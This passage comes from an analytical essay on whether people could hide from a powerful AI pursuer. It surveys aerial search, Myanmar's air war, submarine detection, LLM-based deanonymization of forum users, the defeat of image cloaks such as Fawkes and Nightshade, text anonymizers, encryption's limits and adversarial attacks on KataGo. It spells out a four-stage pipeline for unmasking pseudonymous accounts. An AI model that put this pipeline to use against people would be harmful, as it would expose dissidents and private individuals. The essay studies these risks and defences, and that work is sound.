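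Searchers also get false alarms. If the software in the example mistakes a herder's tent or a few cattle for a hidden group once per thousand square kilometres, the first coverage produces about 149,000 false alarms along with the 6,300 real finds. The searcher then has to send something to check them all. Decoys would add to the total. Ordinary people living in the open would add far more if the searcher wanted only certain people and could not tell them apart from the rest, but they would not be false alarms for a pursuer that wanted to reach everyone.

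### Myanmar's hills since 2021

The Karen families in the hiding villages Scott described were avoiding soldiers on foot. The same army seized power in Myanmar (formerly Burma) in February 2021 and has since attacked Karen villages increasingly from the air. Karen Human Rights Group's *Aircraft coming!* (2024) collects villagers' accounts of the first three years after the coup. People hid in forests, caves and bunkers. They passed on warnings when a jet took off from the town of Dawei, and students reading at night covered their lights with blankets.

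These measures sometimes worked, but the report concludes that "Nowhere in Karen State is safe." In one village in May 2024, an elder saw a plane coming and everybody reached shelter, so nobody was hurt. Another attack in the area that month killed one villager and injured another. Bombs also fell near a temporary school for displaced children, who then became afraid to continue lessons in the forest.

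Hiding also made people ill. Villagers slept in caves and forests without enough mosquito nets, caught malaria, and did not dare go home for treatment. At one site, 300 to 400 people drank from the river they washed in. One villager said that 100 to 200 children fell sick within a week, and thought they would have stayed well if the families had lived apart. Scott made the same argument about epidemics in the old lowland towns. Air attacks had driven people into crowded hiding places, where they lost this benefit of dispersal.

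The number of attacks grew quickly. According to *The war from the sky* (2025) by ACLED, an organization that compiles reports of political violence, the army carried out 197 air strikes between January and May 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in the same months of 2025. ACLED counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event. UN News (2026) reports that air strikes killed at least 982 civilians in 2025, 53 per cent more than the year before.

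It is hard to tell from these records whether rough ground saved anyone. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), which analyses ACLED's data up to June 2026, finds the most air strikes in Sagaing, which includes part of the central plains, and relatively few in both mountainous Karenni and Ayeyarwady, a flat river delta. DVB explains that the army bombed where there was most fighting. The data may also miss attacks in remote areas, which would make the hills look safer than they were. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of terrain from other factors in Myanmar, as Nunn and Puga did for the slave trades.

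Cheaper aircraft have meanwhile changed which places are worth attacking. A paramotor, which is a paraglider with an engine, carries up to three soldiers, who drop bombs by hand or shoot. An expedition against a small, remote village used to cost more than it was worth, but an army risks much less by sending three soldiers on a paramotor with some mortar bombs. ACLED counted two paramotor incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). Most of these attacks were in the central regions. The rights group Fortify Rights documented 304 attacks by paramotors and gyrocopters (small aircraft with a free-spinning rotor) up to mid-January 2026, largely in Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, according to Mizzima's *Fortify Rights report describes Myanmar junta's increased use of paramotors and gyrocopters* (2026).

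Even so, the army has had great trouble governing the people it bombs. Arnold cites an estimate that it had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country in late 2024. Earlier that year, the army had begun conscripting men and buying Chinese drones in bulk. It counter-attacked in 2025, and by August it had retaken several important towns and highways, but not the large rural areas it had lost. Arnold finds that drones were most useful in concentrated battles in and around towns, and doubts that they can pacify the countryside. The resistance suffered most where it tried to hold fixed positions. Units that the army drove out of towns could regroup and return to ambushes.

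ACLED's analysts similarly judged in 2025 that the army's control of the air was unlikely to decide the war on the ground, because it had so few troops on so many fronts, but that it could stop the resistance from running schools, clinics and markets. Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar air strikes force youths into bunker schools* (2025) describes a dozen students in central Myanmar attending classes in a concrete bunker because a strike had destroyed a nearby school and killed at least twenty pupils. Farmers transplanted their rice at night and hid by day. One man sounded a siren up to fifteen times a day through loudspeakers audible eight kilometres away.

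Dispersal is less useful against the present army than it was against a lowland king who wanted taxes. The king lost grain and labour when his subjects scattered, but the army mainly wants to deny its enemies civilian support, and people hiding in the forest cannot give a rival government much. Arnold argues that the army bombs civilians partly to keep them scattered, traumatized and busy surviving.

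The army's use of AI fits the same division between striking people and governing them. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) reports that the army now links AI-enabled cameras to databases of identity and biometric records to find and arrest opponents. Arrests and abductions are most common in the regions it controls tightly, such as Yangon. In contested areas it relies on bombs and arson. During 2026 it has sent groups of two to five jets to strike a single target repeatedly, so ACLED counts fewer attacks, but they kill more people. For now, someone who leaves a city for the hills escapes the cameras but risks airstrikes. ACLED expects the surveillance to spread if the army gains more territory.

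People still hide in difficult terrain, whether by choice or because they are forced to. On 2 December 2026, Radio Free Asia's Burmese-language report *မင်းတပ်နဲ့ ကန်ပက်လက်မှာ တိုက်ပွဲပြင်းထန်နေ* (2026) described heavy fighting around Mindat and Kanpetlet in the Chin hills. It said most residents were too afraid of air attack to stay in their houses and had gone to hide in the forests and mountains.

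The Myanmar war is only a partial test of how well terrain hides people from a well-equipped searcher. Much of the army's air force is old and imprecise, foreign currency for jet fuel is short, and soldiers often desert. The army also does rather little searching. Many of its bombs fall on schools, monasteries and camps, which do not move and are easy to find on a map. By the formula, a hundred aircraft like those in the example would cover the whole country once in about eleven days if they never had to land, so a modest air force could survey all of Myanmar. But the army lacks people to send to the places it can see. An AI system that could build ground robots as easily as aircraft would not have this weakness, and the hills would then protect people much less than they do now.

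### Submarines and mobile missiles

Some of the world's richest states have spent decades searching for submarines that other rich states were trying to hide. Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that they could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed their airfields and missile silos. Light and radar do not carry far in seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. In Koopman's formula, better listening equipment increases W and more search vessels increase L. Quieter engines reduce W, and longer-range missiles increase A because a submarine can then threaten the same targets from a larger area of sea.

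Some people think AI will soon settle this contest in the searcher's favour. Quadir, in an article for City St George's, University of London, argues that AI, sensor networks and uncrewed vessels are eroding the submarine's advantage. Chen reports in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that a Chinese defence-industry study suggests AI could leave a submarine with a 5 per cent chance of escaping attack. The sensors and vessels can listen continuously, and software can combine signals from many places that are too faint to mean anything to a human operator at any one of them.

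In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in International Security, Eli Sanchez examines the main technologies that might expose submarines: quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He concludes that only the use of AI to process sound from passive sonar (which listens without sending out pulses) brings a real improvement, and that this improvement is incremental. He thinks none of the technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today. The Guardian likewise calls much of the news about detection speculative, and points out that most of it comes from China, against which Australia, Britain and the United States formed their submarine pact. A TechRadar article on AI and stealth submarines adds that countermeasures exist to confuse the software.

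Sanchez has the stronger argument for now, because he compares several technologies, while the 5 per cent figure comes from a single study by an industry with an interest in the answer. The two also address slightly different questions. A submarine trying to escape an attack has usually been found already, whereas the security of missile submarines depends mostly on nobody knowing which part of an ocean they are in. But Sanchez's conclusion covers only the near term and the submarines that are best at hiding, so it may not hold against a searcher that could build listening devices by the million.

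On land, the equivalent of the submarine is a missile on a truck. Armed Forces Press (2025) published a proposal for the United States to deploy mobile land-based missiles in case submarines become easier to detect. In the best-known attempt to hunt such missiles, American and allied aircraft spent weeks during the 1991 Gulf War looking for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, much of the time over open desert. A survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the war found no indisputable proof that the aircraft had destroyed a single launcher, as opposed to a decoy or an ordinary truck. The desert gave the launchers little cover, so they must have survived largely through movement, deception and leaving quickly after firing.

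Sensors have improved greatly since 1991. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, and software can search those images far faster than people can. It is much less clear whether this is enough to follow every launcher a large country owns, and governments have good reason to keep the answer secret. A launcher in a tunnel is still invisible from above, and searchers still have to pick out one that looks like a lorry from the other lorries on the road.

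Submarines and launchers have two advantages that fugitives would lack. First, an attacker who wants to avoid retaliation has to find every submarine and launcher at nearly the same time, because a single surviving submarine could fire many missiles. A pursuer could find scattered families one by one over many years, because the families it had not yet reached could not retaliate. Second, states can build better submarines as sensors improve, while people living in a forest would have to rely on whatever they had brought with them.

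People would also have to hide for much longer than a submarine does. Suppose a searcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a given target each day. A submarine would complete a seventy-day patrol unseen about 93 per cent of the time, and could then go home for repairs and food. A family facing the same daily risk would have less than a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years.

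## Can people stay anonymous and unreadable to AI systems?

Most people who want to avoid a powerful institution live in towns, where nobody can stay out of sight for long. They can still try to hide who they are by writing under a pseudonym, or hide what they write by encrypting it. Both make them less legible, as staying off the tax rolls did for hill villagers in Scott's account. Anonymity helps only against a pursuer that is looking for particular people or treats people according to what it knows about them, so it would not protect anyone from an AI that meant to reach everyone.

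A pseudonym has never been much protection against a determined investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had published without names and matched some of them to public profiles on another site, using only a handful of films. But their method needed data in neat tables, which forum comments do not provide. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) notes that such attacks also took expertise, custom engineering and a lot of labour. An investigator might spend hours on one account, so most people were protected because identifying them was not worth the effort, much as a hill village was safe when its grain was worth less than the expedition to collect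 it.

### Naming the people behind the accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have removed that protection. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. A language model summarized what each person had written on the forum, removing names, web addresses and other direct identifiers but keeping details such as universities and hobbies. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

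*Precision* is the share of the names the agent gives that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90 per cent. *Recall* is the share of the people sought whom the agent names correctly, here 226 out of 338, or 67 per cent. An agent that answers only when it is very sure will usually have higher precision and lower recall. How much precision a pursuer needs depends on how it uses the names, since a prosecutor ought to worry that one name in ten is wrong but a secret police force may not.

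At these prices, trying to identify the people behind a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which many governments could easily afford. Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly pick up the same clues that a skilled investigator would, so the main change is that following those clues is now cheap.

The agent did less well on Reddit, a much larger discussion site. It identified 13 of 25 academics, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many of the people asking for advice wrote little that set them apart from other software engineers. The researchers also tested the agent on people who had not revealed their identities. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some personal details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 who had described their past research, and named 11. The researchers judged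 nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify this.

To work with larger numbers, Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system and ran it in the other direction. They started from 987 LinkedIn pages and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

- *Extract.* A language model condenses everything an account has posted into a short biography.
- *Search.* Software turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the 100 accounts whose lists are closest to that of the LinkedIn page.
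- *Reason.* A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all. If it picks one, a stronger model compares that account with the LinkedIn page.
- *Calibrate.* The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system reports only matches above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer names but more reliable ones.

With the threshold set for 99 per cent precision, the system found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. Without the reasoning stage it found 4.4 per cent. A version of the Netflix method, which compared 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages and gave more weight to rare ones, found 0.1 per cent.

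The hardest test used only opinions about films. The researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the main film forum to the same users' posts in five smaller ones. At 99 per cent precision they correctly matched only 2.8 per cent of users, though the older method matched none. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places, and those who had mentioned more were easier to match. At 90 per cent precision, the researchers correctly matched 3.1 per cent of users with one film in common and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more.

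Starting again under a new name gave limited protection. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and searched for each of 5,000 earlier parts among 10,000 later ones. They matched about a third at 99 per cent precision. For this test, they ranked the proposed matches by having a model repeatedly compare two of them and choose the more plausible. This ranking method works only with a large batch of targets, so it suits someone identifying people in bulk better than a stalker with a single victim.

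### How far the results carry over

The people in the main test had once linked their forum profiles to their real identities. A language model later removed the links, but these people had probably not been careful in their other posts either. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Splitting one account in two avoids this problem, but the two halves are more alike than an official account and a secret one. Some of the forum posts may also have been in the models' training data, but that cannot fully explain the results, because they improved when the models spent longer reasoning. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2, date from 2025, so an attacker today would have better ones.

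Hiding in a bigger crowd helps, but slowly. At 90 per cent precision, recall on Hacker News fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fit the line

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 · log₁₀(*N*),

where *N* is the number of candidates, so a crowd ten times as large costs the attacker about nine percentage points. The line gives 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for a hundred million. Both figures lie far outside the range they measured. Splitting into more groups had a similarly weak, logarithmic effect in the aerial search. The results also vary from run to run. At 99 per cent precision, the run that tested crowd sizes found 33.0 per cent of the accounts in the full pool, where the main run had found 45.1.

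A pursuer faces a bigger difficulty if most of the people it is looking for have no secret account at all. Let π be the share who do have one. Then

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*G*).

Here *T* is the share of people with a secret account whom the system matches to the right account, *F* is the share whom it matches to the wrong one, and *G* is the share of people without a secret account for whom it still reports a match. When π is small, even a tiny *G* can produce more false matches than true ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a secret account, the attack would still find about 9 per cent of the accounts at 90 per cent precision. But *G* would then have to be about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system matched none of those 5,000 falsely, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000,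 which would put precision below 2 per cent. Someone searching a whole population for a few dissidents might therefore get a list of mostly the wrong people.

Websites can make bulk copying harder, and AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify anonymous people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will help much, because each stage of identifying someone looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

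### Cloaked pictures

Some people have tried to publish pictures that humans can read but AI systems cannot. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a program that makes tiny changes to photographs before a person posts them online. A face recognition system that learns from those photographs learns the wrong features for that person, so it should fail to recognize her in an unaltered picture from a street camera. The paper reported complete protection against systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but warned that somebody might later defeat the program. People had downloaded the program 500,000 times by April 2021.

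*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. The cloaks worked against an older recognition system, which misidentified 55 to 77 per cent of new photographs of people who had cloaked all their online pictures, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else. The cloaks made no difference after the researchers trained the system on a public set of faces that they had cloaked with the same tools. They also trained a detector that recognized cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so a cloak could draw police attention to the person using it.

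An operator could beat Fawkes without having heard of it, by waiting for newer recognition systems. The updated Fawkes of April 2021 fooled the system it was designed against every time, but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a system that the researchers had built from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Users could not repair the damage by switching tools either. When half of someone's pictures carried the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the error rate was only 6 per cent. A single uncloaked picture could also undo much of the protection, and most people had posted uncloaked pictures before these tools existed.

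Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute the failure to timing. A person chooses a cloak when she posts a picture, and she can't change it once somebody has copied the picture. The operator can then try every recognition method invented over the following years, while her face stays much the same. A better cloak protects only the pictures she posts after it becomes available. The researchers therefore think that users cannot keep up and that only legislation can protect them. Hiding in terrain is different because a Karen family that hears of a new kind of aircraft can at least move its camp.

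The advantage shifts to a person who changes her appearance in front of a camera, for example with make-up or patterned glasses, because the recognition system is already in place and she can adapt to it. Presumably she keeps that advantage only if nobody stores the footage to re-examine later.

Artists have had much the same experience. *Glaze* (2023) presented a tool that slightly alters digital paintings so that image generators cannot learn the artist's style from them. *Nightshade* (2023), from the same team, alters pictures to damage models that train on them, so that a model may draw the wrong subject when a user asks for a particular one. The aim was to make copying without permission expensive enough that companies would respect artists' refusals, which is closer to scorched-earth tactics than to hiding. The two tools had almost nine million downloads between them, according to a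 University of Cambridge article from June 2025.

Attacks on the tools soon followed, including those in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). The Glaze team responded to some early attacks with a new version, according to *GLEAN* (2024). Because anyone can download the tools, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues were able to make many protected images for *LightShed* (2025). They trained software on these images to recognize the alterations, then used it to remove them. The software detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no ordinary ones. By February 2026, attackers no longer needed special software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) showed that general-purpose image models could defeat the protections.

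One of LightShed's makers, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, told the university that he saw a chance to "co-evolve defenses". New defenses may help protect future paintings, and Nightshade could still cause some problems for a company that does not clean its data. Neither protects work that has already been copied, and an artist's old paintings usually show her style.

### Letting an AI rewrite the text

AI can also help people hide. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with all 1,250 interviews from the Anthropic project that Lermen and colleagues had used in part. They kept the 53 whose speakers an AI agent had apparently identified, and tested whether rewriting the interviews would stop three other AI agents from identifying the speakers again.

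The AURA system first uses a model with web search to list details that could identify a speaker, such as an unusual project. Another model rewrites the interview until it can no longer infer those details. AURA then returns to the original, blanks out only the passages that had to change, and writes several replacements for each. It keeps the version that reveals least about the speaker, breaking ties in favour of the one that preserves the most content.

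| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting names, dates and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One AI rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One AI rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier AI anonymizer | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, main version | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges for speakers show results across the three attacking agents. The last column gives the share of links between a speaker's background and opinions that a reader could still recover. Deleting names, the usual practice, left at least half the speakers exposed to at least two of the three agents. Random word replacement is the only method here with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and at its strictest setting it destroyed the text. AURA clearly preserves both privacy and content better than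 the alternatives, but 53 interviews is a small sample, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it will resist future models. A rewritten interview, like a cloaked photograph, cannot be changed to counter those models once it has been published.

Writing style can also identify people, through habits of punctuation, sentence length and word choice. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly named an article's author 82.7 per cent of the time in a targeted test and 15.6 per cent in an open-ended one. When an AI rewrote the articles with guidance on which features gave the author away, the agent did little better than chance in the first test and scored about 1 per cent in the second. Simply asking an AI to paraphrase was less effective, because the paraphrases tended to keep the original sentence structure.

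The bookkeeper could use such a tool today. AURA also worked with models that can run on a user's own hardware, so she would not have to send her drafts to an AI company. She would have to use the tool on everything she posts, starting with her first post, because it cannot change copies of what she has already posted. Hiding identifying details would also make some posts less useful to her. If she has a rare illness and wants to know which local doctor treats it, she needs to mention the illness and the town, which together may identify her.

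### What encryption can promise

Encryption hides a text from everyone without the key. One form, the *one-time pad*, is safe from any computer, however powerful. The sender and the recipient share a secret random string of bits, *k*, as long as the message, *m*. The sender combines them bit by bit into *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The recipient combines *c* with *k* in the same way to get *m* back.

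An eavesdropper who sees *c* can try every key, but this yields every possible message of that length. One key turns *c* into "attack" and another, equally likely key turns it into "defend". Seeing *c* therefore does not change the probability of any message, or P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). A superintelligence could still guess from context or search the recipient's house, but it could learn only the message's length from *c*.

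The guarantee holds only if the pad is truly random, nobody else ever sees it, and the users never use any part of it twice. Combining two messages encrypted with the same part of the pad cancels the key and leaves *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, from which an eavesdropper can often recover both. Two friends who meet could exchange a memory card with enough random bits for all the text they will ever write to each other, but a customer and an online shop cannot.

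Strangers on the internet use *public-key encryption* instead. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key secret to unlock it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who could recover the two primes could work out the secret key. Nobody has proved that recovering them is hard. Whether two strangers can ever communicate securely over a public channel is an open mathematical problem, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, which AI Frontiers also published.

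Whether public-key encryption can be secure depends partly on P versus NP, an open problem that asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer is yes (P = NP), a fast method of breaking every public-key system exists in principle. If the answer is no, public-key encryption might still be insecure, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in the typical cases that encryption uses.

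### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026 AI produced a computer-checked refutation of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October that their models had refuted it (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*).

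The refutation means that the exponent can grow more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, but the number of steps can still be enormous. A method that took 2^√*n* steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis and still need 2^1000 steps for a million variables. To prove P = NP, someone would need a method whose steps grow only like a fixed power of *n*. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, also notes that the result neither shows that P = NP nor gives a practical shortcut for every hard problem. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe.

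The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not directly weaken RSA. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor numbers in less than exponential time, and engineers choose keys long enough to allow for it. The refutation matters more for how far people can trust that a problem is hard when nobody has proved it. Cryptographers trust such a problem largely because many clever people have tried to solve it and failed. The hypothesis had survived 27 years of attempts to refute it, so a long record of human failure is now weaker evidence that a problem is hard.

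AI has also found flaws in encryption itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. It also reported a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for people who already share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use. In late November the company published a possible attack on *structured lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many of the systems that governments are adopting to protect against future quantum computers depend on problems about these grids.

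Anthropic said the lattice result had no practical consequences for today's security but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies did not name the systems, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the lattice attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. He recommends having alternatives ready, including hash-based systems, whose mathematics gives AI less of a pattern to exploit. He runs a company that builds on that kind of mathematics, so he has an interest in the advice, but having a second system to switch to is sensible.

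AI could leave encryption stronger. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that this is an ideal time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the replacements for older systems are still being examined. Any that survive will deserve more trust. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption relies on at once. AI Frontiers takes that possibility seriously, and expects that an intelligence agency that could break encryption this way would keep it secret. People would then keep using encryption that no longer protected them.

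Encrypted messages, like cloaked photographs, cannot be given stronger protection once someone else has a copy. Matishak and Martin report that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read once they are able to. A message that has to stay secret for thirty years must therefore withstand thirty years of progress in code-breaking. A one-time pad avoids this problem, as long as nobody ever finds a copy of the pad.

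### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption does not hide a message from its recipient. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice over an encrypted connection still shows her question to the firm that runs the chatbot. She can send it through a go-between that conceals her account, but the firm still sees her words and could try to match her style to other writing, as *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) points out. Short questions are harder to match than long essays. Some methods also let a computer process data that its operator cannot read.

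Encryption also does not necessarily hide who is talking to whom. A network needs an address to deliver a message, so whoever runs it can usually record the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time and the size. If the bookkeeper calls a cancer clinic, then her sister, then a lawyer who draws up wills, an observer can guess the subject without hearing the calls. Such records are already in the structured form that software handles best, and an AI system could search them for similar patterns across a whole population.

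Tools such as Tor hide these connections by passing traffic through several computers in turn, each of which has the addresses of only the computers immediately before and after it. But an observer who can watch both ends may notice that a burst of data leaves one person's house just before a burst of the same size reaches another's. Delays and dummy messages make this pattern harder to detect, but they also make the connection slower and more expensive. The observer may still be able to see that somebody is using such a system.

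## Do very capable optimizers still have weaknesses that people can use?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares compared resisting a very capable AI to playing chess against a much stronger program, where a person will almost certainly lose. But people have learned to beat Go programs that are far stronger than any human. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Each tries to enclose more territory than the other, and captures the other's stones by surrounding them completely.

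### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program looks ahead from the most promising moves. Programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

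The adversary began with a random network and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses. It could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could estimate KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It played weak early versions first, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passes, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the corrected program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the new adversary won 97 per cent of games. It also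 won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. But Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, studied its games and learned the trick well enough to use it without a computer. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games. Pelrine also won a game after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the same trick against several other leading programs.

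### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its practice games. By May 2023 the old adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this repair and two of their own. They trained new attackers against each one, and all three repairs failed even when the defending program searched deeply:

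| Repair | Games the new attacker won, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the transformer | 78% |

The third repair tested a popular explanation of the flaw, which was that KataGo's network at the time may have had trouble following a ring across the whole board because it processed the board from small neighbourhoods up. A transformer can relate every point to every other directly, but it was vulnerable to the ring as well. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions properly.

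They also found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Pelrine has done this by hand when KataGo was playing without search. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the trick is hard for people to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more deeply.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 existing games, and the earlier repairs had also worked against old attacks.

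KataGo itself switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. According to its update log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The log lists no tests against ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the switch alone has removed the flaw.

People can also beat KataGo without any trick if they start far enough ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, won a match against it by two games to one. He started each game with an advantage of two stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. After losing the first game heavily, he won the second with an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up (Yangcheng Evening News, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은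 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also attributes his comeback to avoiding fights. Someone in hiding is in a similar position, because she only has to keep what she has. But the organizers gave Shin his lead and limited KataGo's time, and a pursuer would not give her either advantage.

### Why fugitives could not easily do the same

Another optimizer found the ring trick. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. Training the adversary took about six years' worth of computing on a single graphics processor, and the adversary could lose as many games as it needed to against an opponent that stayed the same. A family testing whether a kind of netting fools a drone may get only one try, and the drone's operator may change the software the next day.

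A pursuer who knows about the attack also needs less computing than the attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that does not change takes little computing. In their nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They also suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, so that the attacker would no longer have a fixed target.

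Fugitives could look for flaws in advance. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could find a flaw in a publicly available program and use it against a private one. Fugitives would need capable AI of their own to do this, and the pursuer's AI would need to have learned in a similar way.

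A family hiding from an AI might also benefit from a flaw that nobody notices. A Go program's developers can see that it has lost, but a pursuer whose cameras miss a family gets no sign of the mistake. A blind spot that people use to hide may therefore last longer than one they use to fight. A careful pursuer would test for this by hiding objects and checking whether its cameras found them. The family could not tell whether they were in a blind spot or had just been lucky so far.

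### How far ahead anyone can predict

Some things are unpredictable even for a forecaster who knows exactly how they work, because small errors in measuring the starting point grow. Consider a rule that doubles a number and drops whatever is in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2 (because 1.2 loses its 1), then 0.4 and 0.8. If a forecaster knows the rule perfectly but measures the starting number as 0.3001, the error doubles with each step until the forecast is useless.

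| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8256 | 0.0256 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.6048 | 0.2048 |

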